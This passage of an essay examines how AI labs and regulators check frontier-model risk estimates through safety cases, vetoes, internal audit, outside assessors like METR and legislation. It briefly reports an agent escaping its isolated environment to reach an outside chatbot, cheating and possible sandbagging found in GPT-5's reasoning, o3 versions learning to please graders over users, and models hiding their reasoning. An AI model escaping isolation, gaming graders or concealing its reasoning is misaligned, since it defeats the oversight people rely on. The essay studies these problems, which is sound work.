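Under OpenAI's policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree about publishing it. OpenAI has also committed to investigating failures that caused no harm, and to searching for them without waiting for an employee to report one, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But colleagues are most likely to disagree about the incidents that embarrass the company most, which leaves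 the decision to publish those with an internal group.

### Who decides, and who has to make the case

Ideally, different people set the 15% line, measure the model and decide on the release. If the launch managers did all three, they could move the line after a bad result or repeat the measurement until they got a good one.

OpenAI separates some of these jobs. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. But the advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, and the people who can overrule it are also responsible for selling the product.

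OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds more safety reviews. A model must pass one before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before staff start using it, 日本時事新聞 reports.

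If a lab reviews a model before staff start using it, the release is further off and people have less invested in the date. Had our lab done this in early December, it might have found the problem with the search tool while there was still time to build the safeguards before 1 March. Earlier reviews can also create a new pressure, because someone who approved the model in December will look careless if they reject it in February.

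A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough, and the people who want to go ahead must write it. Other industries with dangerous technology already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before a lab continues any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

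With a safety case, our launch managers could not win the February argument by pointing out that nobody had proved the search tool was realistic. They would have to show that the risk was below 15%. An unresolved dispute would count against the release, unlike the one about cold O-rings at Thiokol in 1986, which counted in favour of launching.

The people who write a safety case still have a reason to present the evidence favourably, because they begin with the conclusion they want. One remedy comes from METR, which said in its criticism of Anthropic's pilot report that the company should spell out which evidence would change the conclusion if it were different. A reviewer can then concentrate on those few points.

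OpenAI's guidelines also give several senior people, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, a veto over a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. If three people each vetoed half of the runs that ought to be stopped, and judged independently, together they would stop seven in eight. In practice they would probably stop fewer, because they work for the same chief executive and read the same document.

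Under the guidelines, the safety case and the response to any incident would also count in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run. This could make managers care about safety before a problem arises, but the effect depends on what the company rewards. If managers lose pay whenever somebody reports an incident, they will want fewer reports. At the EPA, judging staff by whether they met deadlines ended up penalizing those who raised objections.

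Another proposal is to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, which takes some decisions away from managers. An incident in September, when one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in its isolated environment, shows why this could matter. The monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has since made the system stop the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

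Somebody also has to check whether people follow these procedures. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has argued that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function, as many large companies have. Internal auditors examine how the company manages its risks and report directly to the board instead of to senior management. They could tell the directors when the reasons recorded in the log don't match the test results, and worried employees could go to them. Schuett also notes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain influence over it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practice.

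Anthropic has something similar in its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which wrote a critical review of the 2025 pilot report. The company published this review alongside METR's, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. An internal review like this can use confidential information, but it counts as an internal audit in Schuett's sense only if the reviewers report to the board.

None of these roles removes the main motive for lowering an estimate, which is that a high one can have consequences the lab wants to avoid. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026. Under the old rules, reaching a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The new rules attach fewer automatic consequences to a threshold. This should make it easier to admit that a model has crossed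 one, but the admission also protects people less. I think the better compromise is to attach consequences that a lab can accept often, such as a compulsory outside review or a few weeks' delay, and keep the drastic ones for much stronger evidence.

### Letting outsiders check

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, a third party must review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" it, according to GovAI. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. A third party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Anthropic argues that broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. GovAI's researchers reply that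 Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors. Since April 2026, version 3.2 of the framework has let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic. The company's log of changes does not mention any use of these powers. If the Trust chose the reviewers itself, the arrangement would resemble the one in Gujarat, where factories no longer picked their own auditors. Approving the company's choice is weaker, because the company can still leave the toughest candidates off its list.

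METR's 2025 pilot review shows how an outside check can work. METR received Anthropic's unredacted report and sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one, whose account broadly matched the company's.

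Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information and would not have to approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. But METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, so the arrangement has not been tested in the harder case, where the reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to release.

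METR had much more access in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment from the company apart from free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

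METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more useful than a general complaint about rigour because a different answer about the threshold would have had consequences.

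The public can check little of the evidence behind such assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. Earlier that year, METR had carried out an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Companies can easily let an assessor publish a short statement on how redactions affect its conclusions, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

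OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November 2026, with staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors". Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

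That last rule is a serious weakness for detecting drift. The most useful employee to hear from may be the tester whose 29% became 12%, and that person won't call if management will find out. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which most earlier outside reviews of AI models lacked.

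Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He and others want AI companies to be audited more like companies in established industries. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information, which they would use to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against common standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's work at Anthropic was unusually thorough, but it ended in October after eleven weeks, so it falls well short of the top level.

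These arrangements address different weaknesses. Brundage's proposal is mainly about what auditors can see and verify, while Anthropic's Trust has some say in who the auditors are. The Gujarat experiment also changed who paid them. METR avoids the payment problem by taking no money from the company it evaluates, but it still needs that company to invite it back.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law mostly requires large AI companies to assess their risks and publish something about the results. It does much less to make the assessors independent.

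California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. GovAI notes that these developers must also report to the state every quarter.

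SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowing. It protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. The EPA's Inspector General applied the same standard of proof. But a tester who reports only that a figure of 12% should be 21% may not be reporting a danger serious enough to be protected.

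New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not add the kind of whistleblower protections that California's law provides.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on independence. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must report the risks of each of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, and must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. Signatories also commit not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about these risks to the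 authorities.

Much of this applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers released models, but internal models only in some cases. California may add rules on auditing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for two bills there, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

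### AI models as assessors

An AI model could read every draft, test result and message behind an estimate, which no human reviewer has time to do, and it has no promotion at stake. METR already uses AI for part of this work. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the August risk report, and the model criticized part of it.

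But an AI reviewer may have learned to please whoever grades it. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often. This suggests that training can make a model attentive to the answer its grader wants, much like the workers in Prendergast's theory of yes-men. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 flattered Anthropic, because the experiment did not involve risk reports and the run included no safety training.

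Reading the AI reviewer's reasoning may not reveal the problem. METR also thought training could teach a model not to write down its reasoning about unwanted goals, especially if the developer had penalized such reasoning.

A lab can test an AI reviewer more thoroughly than a human one. It could give a thousand copies the same files, tell half that the company hopes for a low rating and the other half that it hopes for a high one, and compare the answers. Jørgensen's software experiments did much the same with people, but each person could take part only once. The lab could also make a few deliberate omissions in a draft and count how many the reviewer finds. Someone outside the launch team should write the reviewer's instructions, because the wording could easily reveal the hoped-for rating.

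### Objections to more checking

Insiders know their models better than outside reviewers do and supply most of the evidence reviewers use, but they may not have checked every claim they make. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Anthropic had the information to check this, but investigated further only because METR asked for details. It then found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

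Review is also slow. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, although Claude Opus 4 had been available since May. A lab that releases a new model every two or three months can't wait that long each time. It could instead have outsiders review an argument that applies to several models. The pilot report did this by defining which future models it covered, and METR agreed with the extension. For each new model, reviewers would then need only to check whether it fits the definition, though a lab in a hurry will be tempted to say that it does.

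Publishing details of a biological test might help an attacker, and publishing details of training might help a competitor. Reviewers can often see such material without publishing it, and sometimes technology lets them run a test without seeing it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI ran unpublished test questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment. Both sides approved the code beforehand, the model and the questions were encrypted when they entered, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. This solves the problem for a standard test, but people still need to talk to resolve a dispute about whether a search tool was realistic.

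Overestimating risk also does harm. If three leaders can each veto a training run, and each wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones, together they could stop about 14%. Needless safeguards can also block legitimate medical research or delay a useful product.

These costs are a reason to choose the threshold carefully, not to lower the estimate. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, C the cost of adding safeguards to a harmless model, and D the cost of leaving them off a dangerous one. The lab should add the safeguards when

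p × D > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + D). Our lab's 15% line therefore implies that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is only about 5.7 times as costly as adding them needlessly. That seems far too low for a biological weapon, unless very few dangerous models would ever lead to an attack. A director can see this ratio and challenge it, whereas a manager who quietly changes 21% to 12% has made the same trade-off without anyone being able to object.
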